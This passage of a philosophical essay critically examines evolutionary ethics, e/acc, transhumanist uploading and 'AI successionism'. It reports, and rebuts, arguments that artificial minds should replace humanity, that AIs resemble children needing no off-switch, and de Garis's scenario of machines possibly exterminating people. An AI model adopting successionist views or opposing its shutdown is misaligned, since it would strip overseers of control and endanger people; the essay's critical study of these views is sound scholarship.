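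Julian Huxley tried to answer both his grandfather and Moore in his own Oxford lecture, "Evolutionary Ethics", in 1943. He told his grandfather's followers that human evolution now works through ideas and institutions, so moral effort is part of evolution rather than a revolt against it. He replied to Moore that he did not need to define good as whatever comes later. One of the many directions evolution had taken had led to beings who find some experiences valuable in themselves. He concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities of that kind, to respect and develop each person's individuality, and to build a society that allows both.

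The philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture in *Mind* the following year. He accepted that knowledge of evolution may help people predict the results of their actions, but denied that it can show which results are good. His objection succeeds, and Julian Huxley's own wording supports it. Evolution led to tapeworms as well as humans, and Huxley singled out the human line because he already valued what humans can experience. He used his values to choose the trend, so the trend did not support them. Huxley's three principles are attractive, but a reader could accept all of them without having heard of evolution.

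### Stewart's survival argument

Stewart knows this history and is more careful. In the manifesto, he says he derives each "ought" from another "ought" and relevant facts, which is valid. In *Moral Knowledge*, Nuccetelli similarly notes that evolutionary theorists in ethics now seem able to claim that they do not infer duties from the course of evolution alone. Stewart's argument then depends on which value he starts from and whether his facts are right. He makes two separate claims, one about survival and one about meaning.

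Stewart's claim about survival is that if humanity wants above all else to survive and thrive indefinitely, it must align its development with evolution's trajectory. Stewart considers this as certain as the rule that people who want above all to live must not swallow a lethal dose of poison. The claim is a prudential conditional, a statement of how people can get something they are assumed to want, not of whether they should want it.

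Nobody has seen a planetary civilisation leave the evolutionary trajectory and die, so the claim that leaving is fatal lacks the kind of evidence doctors have about poison. The nearest evidence comes from other lineages, and bacteria that never joined a larger organism have lasted for billions of years. Stewart replies in the manifesto that bacteria left to themselves are unlikely to survive the death of the Sun. That is probably true, but escaping requires spacecraft, which several separate societies could build.

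Stewart's own work also gives a good reason to doubt his conditional. In *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* (2010), he writes that a global society, once it exists, has no immediate competitors, and that there is "nothing to stop" it from using its technology indefinitely to satisfy "stone age" desires. He expects advanced life from other planets to be cooperative, and in 2019 he added that it would probably have a strict policy of not interfering. Such life would be very unlikely to eliminate a backward but peaceful Earth. A society could guard against the remaining dangers, such as asteroids, with good telescopes and rockets, without being devoted to evolution.

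A single global society might even be less likely to survive. If three independent societies each had a one in ten chance of dying out in some period, the chance that all three would do so is one in a thousand. A single society would match that only if its chance of dying out were a hundred times lower than each of theirs. Stewart has a better case on today's Earth, where societies can bomb one another and so are not independent. Preventing nuclear war and limiting global warming require worldwide cooperation. But separate states cooperated in this way when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, and they did not have to become a planetary organism with its own goals to do it.

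It is also unclear who would survive. Stewart hopes that Earth's future society will "repeatedly sacrifice what it is for what it can become". A person who avoids poison stays alive, but humanity might align itself with the trajectory and still be replaced by something else, which would leave its wish to survive unfulfilled.

### Meaning from taking part

Stewart thinks alignment would give people a purpose even if it were unnecessary for survival. He argues that if humanity ended without contributing to any continuing process, its science, art and political struggles would all have been for nothing.

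The philosopher Thomas Nagel had answered this kind of argument in "The Absurd" (1971). He argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same token nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. A nurse who eases a patient's pain today has done something worthwhile, even though both will be dead in a century.

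Nagel also imagined people learning that other creatures were raising them for food. Their role in something larger would not make their lives meaningful. A role gives someone purpose only if the larger project is worth serving, so Stewart has to show that advancing evolution is worthwhile before he can use it to make lives worthwhile. He starts from a value that most people share in some form, which is to favour life over death and oblivion. But a planet covered in healthy bacteria has plenty of life, so this value does not favour intelligence. Stewart compares people who reject his wider conclusions to children who never manage to leave home for school. This explains why they disagree but does not answer their objections.

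Stewart (2026), in *The meaning of life in a universe whose ultimate origins are unknown*, asks whether humanity's evolutionary role would still be meaningful given the many possible origins of the universe. He accepts that there may be infinitely many hypotheses about these origins and that current knowledge cannot rule them out. Using methods for deciding under radical uncertainty, he concludes that these possibilities broadly reinforce his case. In 2010 he had advised intelligent beings to act as if the universe were developing towards something, because if it was, they could contribute only by acting that way.

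This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and it has the same weakness. Beings who spread through the universe might be rewarded, or the universe might be an experiment that its makers will end as soon as anyone spreads through it. Without evidence, neither hypothesis deserves more weight. Stewart could fairly answer that knowledge and skill are useful under most hypotheses, but this supports learning more before acting and gives no special support to larger organisations or greater intelligence.

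### Effective accelerationism

Some writers make the same inference from physics instead of biology. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an internet movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as bayeslord wrote that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". By this they meant a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that are better at finding free energy (energy available to do work) and converting it to "utility".

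There is a real result about bias in thermodynamics. For a small system whose surroundings are at temperature *T*, a sequence of changes that gives off heat *Q* is

*e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

times as likely as the exact reverse sequence, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the ratio is about 22,000. This explains why some changes are hard to undo. But it compares a change with its own reversal, not one possible future with another, so it does not show that clever civilisations are likelier than stupid ones or than none.

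Even if physics did favour greater use of energy, people would not need intelligence to bring it about. Painting the Sahara black would make it absorb perhaps 500 trillion watts more sunlight, nearly thirty times the power humanity uses. Nobody in the movement proposes this, presumably because the paint would not produce anything of value. The word "utility" in the movement's formula makes the project sound worth pursuing, but thermodynamics does not define what counts as utility.

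Another accelerationist argument is that nobody can stop the acceleration, so people might as well embrace it. If that is true, the process does not need anyone's help. If people can slow it down, they need a reason not to, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't give them one, because a society that slows down obeys that law too.

### Is more intelligence better?

An advocate could drop evolution and physics and simply say that more intelligence is better. Greater intelligence certainly helps people to cure diseases and predict storms. But the same knowledge of chemistry helps one person to make a medicine and another to make a nerve gas. Suppose that a mind has a probability *p* of having good aims, and that each unit of ability does an amount of good *G* if its aims are good and an amount of harm *H* if they are bad. Adding ability is then worthwhile on average only if

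*pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

If the possible harm is nine times the possible good, the mind's aims must be more than 90 per cent likely to be good.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which he named in a 2012 paper, implies that ability does not settle this probability. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A chess program shows why the thesis is plausible. Programmers can make one play losing chess, in which each side tries to get rid of its own pieces, largely by changing the rules and the way the program scores positions, and it can still search as many moves ahead.

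The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind could not represent a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not show that intelligent minds will usually have bad goals. Stewart gives it some support in his 2010 paper, where he remarks that humans generally use reasoning to find better ways of achieving their ends rather than to choose them.

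Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, reply that better reasoners should be better at discovering moral facts, as they are with mathematical facts. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn that cruelty is wrong and stop being cruel.

This reply depends on what kind of moral facts there are. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* defines a creature as flourishing if it has highly developed abilities to perform its species' characteristic functions, which solve that species' problems in life. A wasp whose larvae eat a living caterpillar from the inside may flourish in this sense. If a brilliant artificial mind investigated its own flourishing, it might discover facts about minds like itself that gave it no reason to care about people. The realist therefore needs moral facts that apply to every reasoner.

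The reply also depends on moral knowledge leading to action. Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motive to avoid it, though they usually grant that a stronger motive can override a weak moral one. Others think that a person could know an act is wrong and not care. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The survey measured opinions, which may be mistaken, and philosophers' behaviour is not a very good guide to a machine's. Still, the result counts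 against the idea that moral insight reliably controls behaviour.

A realist could instead define intelligence to include wisdom about what to pursue, which would make more intelligence better almost by definition. But then an evolutionary trend towards larger brains or better problem-solving would no longer count as a trend towards intelligence, and the advocate would have to find evidence of growing wisdom.

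### Ever more capable tyrannies

Suppose historians discovered a different trend, in which tyrannies in every region and period have become better at predicting revolts and each has lasted longer than the one before. Historians understand why this happens. A tyranny that watches its subjects closely can raise larger armies and conquer its freer neighbours. These states are also becoming more intelligent as organisations.

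All the arguments above would apply to this trend. Rulers who wanted their state to survive would have a prudential reason to make it more tyrannical. An informer could find purpose in serving a process that would outlast him. Yet almost anyone outside the government would take the discovery as a warning and a reason to resist, even if they were unlikely to succeed.

If people should support an evolutionary trend towards cooperation but oppose one towards tyranny, they must be judging trends by where they lead. This holds even if evolution does lead towards cooperation, as Stewart might object. Stewart wants limits on global government so that it cannot exploit or dominate people, and he says that freedom is necessary to maximise a society's ability to evolve. If a regime could adapt faster by leaving its scientists free and controlling everyone else, he would have to give up either these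 safeguards or his argument for them.

Stewart also wants his movement to gain power. His *Strategies for Advancing Evolution* recommends recruiting the rich and powerful, partly because they can spread the movement's worldview faster. It also advises supporters inside governments and companies that do not openly share its goals to favour sympathisers when they promote staff and award funds. He expects this to make violent revolution unnecessary, and he may be right. But the taxpayers and shareholders who fund these organisations have not agreed to this, and they have a right to object whichever way evolution is going.

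### Steering without a trajectory

People can have good reasons to direct evolution without believing that it has a direction. The biologist David Sloan Wilson makes such a case in ProSocial World's *Writing Evolution into Humanist Manifesto IV* (2017). American humanists hoped in their 1973 manifesto to alter the course of human evolution, but in their 2003 manifesto they described evolution as unguided. Wilson wants humanists to recognise in a future manifesto that people can partly guide cultural evolution, and that they need to, because what is adaptive often departs from the goal of "an abundant and meaningful life for all". Cigarettes, for example, spread around the world because they are addictive and profitable, but someone who cares about health has a reason to reverse their spread.

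An argument of this kind depends on a value, such as health, freedom or knowledge, and on evidence that people can promote it at an acceptable risk. It does not depend on an evolutionary trend, and a trend away from the value makes the argument more urgent. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that gene variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people with more of these variants tended to have fewer children. The average genetic score fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. If people should promote whatever evolution tends towards, they should help this decline continue. Someone who values education for its own sake would want to counteract it, and would probably start by funding schools, since the time Icelanders spent in education rose greatly over the same period despite the genetic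 change.

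## Transhumanist proposals for engineering future minds

Transhumanists have proposed several ways of making minds more intelligent, from better schools to moving the mind out of the body. Most of these proposals are meant to let existing people continue as more intelligent minds rather than be replaced by successors. They can do this only if each person is still the same person afterward.

### Bernal's mechanical humans

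Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), complained that a civilised worker lives by his mind, but that his limbs are "mere parasites" which take nine-tenths of the energy in his food. This was an exaggeration, since resting muscles use only about a fifth of the body's energy, roughly the same as the brain. He expected the first mechanical human to be an accident victim, an eminent physiologist with a broken neck who has to give up either his body or his life. Surgeons would keep his brain alive with fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments. If he found the result tolerable, others would follow, and a normal life might then go through four stages:

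1. A person spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, free to enjoy dancing, poetry and love-making.
2. Surgeons move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder with an artificial heart and lungs, and attach mechanical limbs and new senses, such as sight in infra-red.
3. The brain lives for 300 to 1,000 years and joins others by wireless in a compound mind, whose dying members pass their memories to the rest.
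4. Synthetic parts gradually replace the brain cells themselves.

A small part of what transhumanists propose now exists. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive a brain implant from the company Neuralink, and he used it to play chess on a computer. The implant has about a thousand electrodes in a brain of 86 billion neurons.

Bernal admitted that an unaltered person might control the same machines from outside, but he replied that human nature must sooner or later become the limiting factor. That limit may be in the brain, however, which the cylinder leaves unchanged. Bernal also admitted that altering the body would affect the mind unpredictably, that people would probably go ahead anyway, and that this might "wreck the whole organism". His scheme is therefore deliberate at each step but has little of the foresight that intentional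 evolution requires.

Bernal thought something like it had "about an even chance" of happening, though not to everyone. Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would change themselves and move into space. The rest would stay on Earth in comfort, in what he called a "human zoo", so well managed that they would not know they were in one. If the two kinds could not share a world, the changed humans might reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. He saw obstacles to this split in science's need for recruits from the whole population and in scientists' loyalty to humanity, but he expected both to weaken. The outcome would be continuation for the tenth who changed but succession for everyone else, because beings they could not control would have taken over the future.

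### Changing everyone or letting each person choose

Huxley wanted the species to transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The methods in his 1957 essay were mostly social. He wanted researchers to find out what people are capable of and schools to develop it, and he thought ordinary people could learn techniques of spiritual experience much as they learn dancing or tennis. He called ugly towns immoral. He did not mention surgery or thinking machines, but he did want a population policy that put the quality of people before their number. Two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

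Schools and handsome towns seem too weak to produce the existence he predicted, one as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's. Peking man's brain was about three-quarters the size of a modern one, and education could not have closed that gap. But schooling has one advantage over Bernal's surgery, since nobody doubts that the child who starts school is the same person as the adult who leaves it.

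The philosopher Max More wanted far more powerful technology than Huxley did, but rejected rule by experts. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. According to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the principles were the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism. More wanted people to live indefinitely, to enhance their brains with drugs and computers, and finally to combine with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis". He called humanity a transitory stage in the development of intelligence, meaning that people themselves would move on to the next stage rather than be replaced. Each person would decide whether and how to change.

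This freedom makes it harder to say that anyone is directing evolution, since nobody aims at the combined result. Max More considered this an advantage, because many experiments at once reveal mistakes better than a central plan does. He is probably right about changes that people can undo, such as taking a drug, but someone who gave up their body and regretted it could not easily get it back.

### Six epochs and a new cosmism

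The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same transformation part of a history of the universe. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divided this history into six epochs, according to what carries the information:

1. Physics and chemistry: the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: DNA.
3. Brains: patterns of neural activity.
4. Technology: the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology.
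6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads and saturates matter and energy.

Kurzweil expected the fifth epoch to begin with the singularity, a period of extremely rapid technical change that he dated to 2045. He kept that date in a sequel published in 2024. In the sixth epoch, intelligence would spread as far as the speed of light allowed, reorganising matter into the best possible computers.

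Kurzweil's list has two forecasts after four descriptions, which makes the forecasts look like the next terms in a series. He continues the series on the grounds that each stage creates the tools for the next. This explains why brains had to come before computers, but it does not show that one stage leads to another. Kurzweil also offers little to people who would rather not take part, whereas Bernal's proposal left them the Earth. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Kurzweil's warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

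The computer scientist Ben Goertzel took the name of his philosophy from the Russians. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) begins with ten convictions, which the futurist Giulio Prisco first drafted. According to these, humans will merge with technology, upload their minds to computers and roam the universe, and intelligent life will steer the evolution of the cosmos. Prisco explained that "will" expresses an intention rather than a prediction of inevitability. The intention still needs evidence that people can carry it out, and Goertzel refers readers to Kurzweil for much of that evidence.

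Goertzel shares the Russians' hopes of settling space, defeating death and controlling the cosmos, as well as Tsiolkovsky's belief that all matter has some form of awareness. He also expects people to resurrect the dead, by "copying them to the future". But he drops Fedorov's idea of a debt to one's ancestors, which made resurrection a duty, and leaves Fedorov out of his short history of the word "cosmism". The manifesto presents resurrection as one of many things that technology will make possible, and its main values are joy, growth and choice. Like the Biocosmists, Goertzel removes the compulsion from Fedorov's project, and with it the reason to put the dead first.

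### Altman's merge

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, gave a defensive reason for joining minds with machines. He argued that people will build superhuman artificial intelligence unless they destroy themselves first. In his view, two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so the best outcome is for humans and machines to form one team. Otherwise, people may be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

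He thought that the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and that it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or just close friendship with a chatbot. Friendship would not remove the conflict that worried him, because friends still have separate interests. Electrodes might remove it if they joined the aims of the two sides, but then it matters whose aims prevail. His argument also assumes that the machine would want to dominate. If designers could prevent this, people would not need to merge for safety, and if they could not, merging would connect a hostile mind to people's brains.

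On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres, a philosopher who opposes the merge, finds this hard to believe from someone who said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. Torres argues that uploaded minds would be a new species, and that the rich would not let everyone else join them. The argument about access is serious, and Bernal's zoo shows where exclusion could lead. But Torres is wrong to say that the enslavement and elimination of humanity is Altman's "best-case scenario". Altman's essay used that phrase for the merge, and he wanted a team whose members all care about one another.

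The two statements therefore both oppose replacement, but they describe the machine differently. In the 2017 statement it is a rival species with wants of its own, while in the other it is a tool, which has none. Torres also quotes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems could replace people in most jobs even if their makers thought of them as tools, so whether the promise is kept depends on how people use them.

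### Would the same person come out?

Suppose that Ruth, a retired translator of seventy, wants a more capable mind. Engineers might offer her one of three procedures:

- *Gradual replacement*: tiny machines replace her neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send the same signals. At one a second this would take about 2,700 years, so finishing in ten years would require some 270 replacements a second.
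- *Scan and copy*: a laboratory records the structure of her brain and runs it as a program. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which they had first cut into thin slices. It had about 140,000 neurons, and Ruth's brain has some 600,000 times as many.
- *Merging*: surgeons connect her brain to an artificial mind, which takes over more and more of her remembering and reasoning.

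Philosophers disagree about what makes a later being the same person as an earlier one. Some think a person is a soul. Others, such as Eric Olson, think she is a living animal, and still others think she survives as long as enough of her working brain does. John Locke's successors appeal to the memories, intentions and character that connect the stages of a person's life, and usually add that only one later being can inherit them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that these psychological connections are what people should care about, even when the later being is not the same person.

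| Ruth survives if this continues | Gradual replacement | Scan and copy | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her soul | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Her living body | Probably, if her body stays alive | No | Yes, while her body lives |
| Her working brain | Disputed | No | Yes, while her brain keeps working |
| Her psychology, in one successor | Yes | Yes, if the original is gone | Yes, unless the machine overwrites it |
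| Parfit: psychology matters, identity does not | As good as survival | About as good as survival | Good to the extent that the connections remain |

Copying is the hardest case. Suppose a harmless scanner records Ruth's brain at noon and the copy starts running five minutes later. If the staff then told Ruth they were about to kill her, the copy would be little comfort. Yet a scanner that destroys her brain at noon differs only in killing her earlier, and it is hard to see how an earlier death could turn the copy into her. Locke's successors answer that the copy is Ruth only if there is no other candidate. Parfit thought this showed that identity is the wrong thing to care about, because whatever matters in Ruth's relation to her copy cannot depend on whether another candidate is alive.

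Gradual replacement seems safer, since nobody believes that losing one neuron could kill Ruth. Bernal relied on this when he wrote that replacing a brain cell with a synthetic one would not destroy "the continuity of consciousness". But small harmless steps can add up to a large change, as when someone goes bald one hair at a time. Electronic neurons also might not support experience at all, though the philosopher David Chalmers argues that they would. If Ruth's experience faded during the procedure while her brain signals stayed the same, she would still sincerely describe an apple as bright red even though she now saw it as dull pink. Chalmers thinks it implausible, though not impossible, that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.

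Kurzweil recognised that gradual replacement and copying can end with the same machine. He concluded that a person is a pattern that persists as its material changes, like the shape water makes as it flows past rocks. But this view has the problem of duplicates that Semenova faced, since a pattern can exist in two places at once. Goertzel holds that whether something is a pattern depends on the mind that perceives it. If people are patterns of that kind, whether Ruth has survived could depend on who perceives her. Goertzel acknowledges deep questions about how far and how fast a mind can change without losing its identity.

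Merging could turn from continuation into succession without anyone noticing when. Suppose that the machine starts with the same capacity as Ruth's brain and doubles it every year. After *n* years, her brain supplies

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

of the total, which is about 0.1 per cent after ten years. A small share need not mean that she has gone, because a pilot contributes very little of an aircraft's power but still decides where it goes. What matters is whether the decisions still come from Ruth's memories and values. One test would be to disconnect the machine and see whether she could carry on as herself.

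If the psychological theories are right, uploading everyone would continue humanity, but if people are animals or brains, everyone would die and copies would take their place. Asking the copies would not settle the matter, because they would remember volunteering and sincerely report that the procedure had worked, whether or not it had.

An individual can reduce the risk by waiting. If Ruth has fifteen good years left, a destructive scan today would risk all of them on a disputed theory. She could take the same gamble when she is dying, unless dementia has destroyed her memories by then. Bernal's injured physiologist has much less to lose. A society that uploaded everyone at once would have nobody left to carry on if the theory proved false.

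### Can designers improve on evolution?

Even a change that someone survives might leave her worse off. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, observe that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often backfire when people do not understand them well. Their heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to ask why, if a change would be an improvement, evolution has not already made it. They accept three classes of answer:

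- *changed trade-offs*: conditions are different now. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but many people today have more food than they need.
- *value discordance*: people want something other than what spreads genes. Contraception is an obvious example.
- *evolutionary restrictions*: evolution could not produce the change, has not had time to, or would have had to pass through a harmful stage first.

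If none of these answers applies, they presume that the change has a hidden drawback. In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest that the feeling that enhancement is arrogant may come from this practical worry rather than from ethics.

An experiment on mice illustrates the heuristic. In 1999 Joe Tsien's team at Princeton reported giving mice extra copies of NR2B, a gene for part of a receptor that helps to strengthen connections between neurons. The mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Restriction does not explain why evolution had not done this, since ordinary mice have the gene and use it more when they are young. Value discordance does not explain it either, because a wild mouse also benefits from remembering where it found food. Changed trade-offs might, but only if someone could identify a disadvantage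 of better memory in the wild. Researchers following the heuristic would therefore look for one, and in 2001 Min Zhuo's team found a likely candidate. After an injury that caused inflammation, the altered mice showed stronger signs of lasting pain. One success does not show how often the heuristic is right, and a person with good painkillers might still accept the risk of more pain for a better memory.

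The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who defended deliberate genetic change with Powell, objects to the view of evolution as a master engineer whose finished work people should be afraid to change. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argues that bad designs can persist as long as animals reproduce, that selection does little to benefit animals afterwards, and that no design is ever finished because the environment keeps changing.

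The gene PCSK9, which helps to keep cholesterol levels up, is evidence for his argument. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported on a fifteen-year study of Americans in which 2.6 per cent of the Black participants had a variant that disables one copy of the gene. These carriers had an 88 per cent lower risk of coronary heart disease than the other Black participants. Heart disease usually kills people after they have had their children, so natural selection would have favoured the variant only weakly.

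This objection does not refute the heuristic, because Bostrom and Sandberg already accept each of Buchanan's points as a possible answer. Late heart disease is a case of value discordance, and an old design that evolution cannot replace is a case of restriction. But if Buchanan is right, such answers should be common, and failing to think of one is weak evidence of a hidden drawback.

The heuristic is least useful for the most ambitious proposals. Evolution could not have made electronic neurons, so anyone who wants to give them to Ruth can easily answer the challenge. That removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the devices would work. Bernal thought designers had an advantage because they can start afresh, whereas nature can only modify existing parts, as when a fish's swim bladder became a lung. Biologists now think swim bladders evolved from lungs, but he was right that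 nature works by modification. However, each modification had to work in a living animal before another could build on it. Designers who start afresh lose that check and need a substitute, such as replacing a few neurons in one volunteer, waiting several years, and keeping the means to reverse the operation.

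## Artificial minds as successors to humanity

Uploading and merging would let people take part in a future of artificial minds. Some writers think such a future would be worth creating even if no human took part in it. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Belonging to the human species does not matter in itself.
2. Artificial minds could have more of what does matter, such as happiness, knowledge or new kinds of experience.
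3. Whoever can have more of it should inherit the future.
4. Therefore, humans should build such minds and give way to them.

Journalists and critics now call people who accept the conclusion *AI successionists*. The best-known advocates each rely on different parts of the argument, and some claim less than the label suggests.

### Mind children, Cosmists and worthy successors

Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, regarded machines as humanity's offspring. He therefore didn't think the future depended on moving human minds into computers, though *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon doing this to a patient. He called the machines "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage quoted by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). In *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give these children every advantage and to bow out once people had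 nothing left to contribute. He hoped tame machines would first support humans in a comfortable retirement, at least for a while.

Moravec also drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, which made organic molecules that helped them grow, until those molecules could reproduce without them. Moravec expected a similar takeover, in which culture would no longer need DNA once machines could maintain and improve themselves. The comparison does not support his description of the machines as our children. On Cairns-Smith's account, the organic molecules did not have to copy any pattern from the clay, so we need not have inherited anything from it.

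The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected people to go to war over such machines, which he called artilects. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted a split between Cosmists, who would want to build artilects even if these might exterminate humanity, and Terrans, who would kill the Cosmists if nothing else could stop them. He thought the war could leave billions dead, and he sided, uneasily, with the Cosmists. They have little in common with Fedorov, who wanted to resurrect all the dead. They can also accept the risk of extinction without believing that humans ought to give way to machines. But the risk falls on everybody. With 8.3 billion people alive, even a 1 per cent chance of killing them all means 83 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused on the higher estimates.

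Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He says it must be conscious and have *autopoiesis*, a biological term for self-making that he uses to mean the ability to keep evolving and to produce new kinds of experience and value. He calls his outlook "axiological cosmism" (axiology is the theory of value).

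A conscious mind that never stopped growing would meet these criteria even if it enjoyed cruelty, which the orthogonality thesis allows. Faggella might reply that humans shouldn't impose their own moral standards on the cosmos. But his definition makes human approval the test of worthiness, and people can only judge a successor by their own standards.

### Sutton's case that succession is coming

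Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on machines that learn from reward. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

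Patel accepted all four steps, but they are less certain than Sutton made them sound. If each were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

Restraint is sometimes possible without a world government. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since, although a human clone would earn its makers far less than a superhuman machine. Sutton's inference that greater intelligence leads to power is also doubtful. The cleverest humans seldom run countries, even though humans have power over chimpanzees, and Sutton remarked that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bomb. His conclusion also covers "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as well as AI, so it could come true without anyone being replaced.

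Sutton also claims that people should welcome succession. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends embracing it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that the universe has had four great stages, which produced stars, planets, life and now designed things. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designers understand what they make, so they can improve it faster. This doesn't describe today's AI very well, because its engineers are still closer to animal breeders than to designers of this kind.

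Sutton also told Patel that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was on offer. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. But if succession is inevitable, it will happen even to those who refuse it, so he can call it voluntary only for people who already agree with him.

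Sutton also compares AIs to children. In remarks to the writer David Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents don't need one, because a small child can't do much damage and society claims the power, through police and courts, to stop adults who try to kill their neighbours. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

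### Does the species matter?

Sutton is right on that narrow point. If an alien felt pain when burned, its pain would matter even though it lacked human DNA. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for discounting the suffering of other species. Sigal Samuel recalls in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over.

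Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required human bodies. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits. A father can buy shoes for his daughter without thinking she is more valuable than the girl next door, and he can agree that the girl's father should put his own daughter first. In the same way, people can care especially about humanity's future without believing that the universe would be worse if the future belonged to another species.

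Panickssery adds that biology gave her this preference, but that does little to justify it. One reader replied that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Racists, too, say that they merely prefer their own kind. A better defence would appeal to people's relationships with their parents, children and friends, and to the unfinished work they hope others will continue. Bernard Williams defended a loyalty of this sort in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought that if wise and benevolent aliens concluded that the world would be better without us, it would be reasonable to ask a human who agreed with them whose side he was on.

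Loyalty to humanity permits people to keep a future of their own, but it doesn't entitle them to the whole future or justify harming others. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not poison the neighbour's. If machines can suffer, it would be wrong to create miserable ones just because they are useful, and a human society that did so would deserve much of the successionists' criticism.

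### Would the machines feel anything?

If experience is what matters and machines can have it, it is easy to defend the claim that they could have more of it than humans. Faster computers could run a conscious program faster. At ten times human speed, it would experience eighty years in eight calendar years, and its owners could also make copies.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that artificial minds will soon be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The philosopher John Searle had earlier made a related point, that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Defenders of machine consciousness reply that a simulated calculator really does add. They need to show that experience is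 more like addition than like rain. Their best argument is probably David Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one.

Asking a machine whether it is conscious will not settle the question. Developers train language models on what people have written about their feelings, so a model can produce a moving account of an inner life whether or not it has one. A company can also train its model to deny having feelings. Seth thinks conscious machines become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

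Doubt alone does not defeat the successionist, however. Let *p* be the probability that the machines would be conscious, and suppose that their future would be worth *V* times as much as humanity's if they were and nothing if they were not. Someone who goes by averages will prefer their future when

*pV* > 1.

If *V* is 1,000, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough. But this compares only two options. People could also build the machines without giving way to them, or do more research on consciousness before deciding, and both would preserve the human future while the doubt remained. The cosmologist Martin Rees apparently makes consciousness the deciding condition, since Faggella's *Martin Rees* presents his view under the title "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness is surely necessary for a worthy successor, but it isn't sufficient, because cattle are conscious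 too and humans don't have to step aside for them.

### Why not both?

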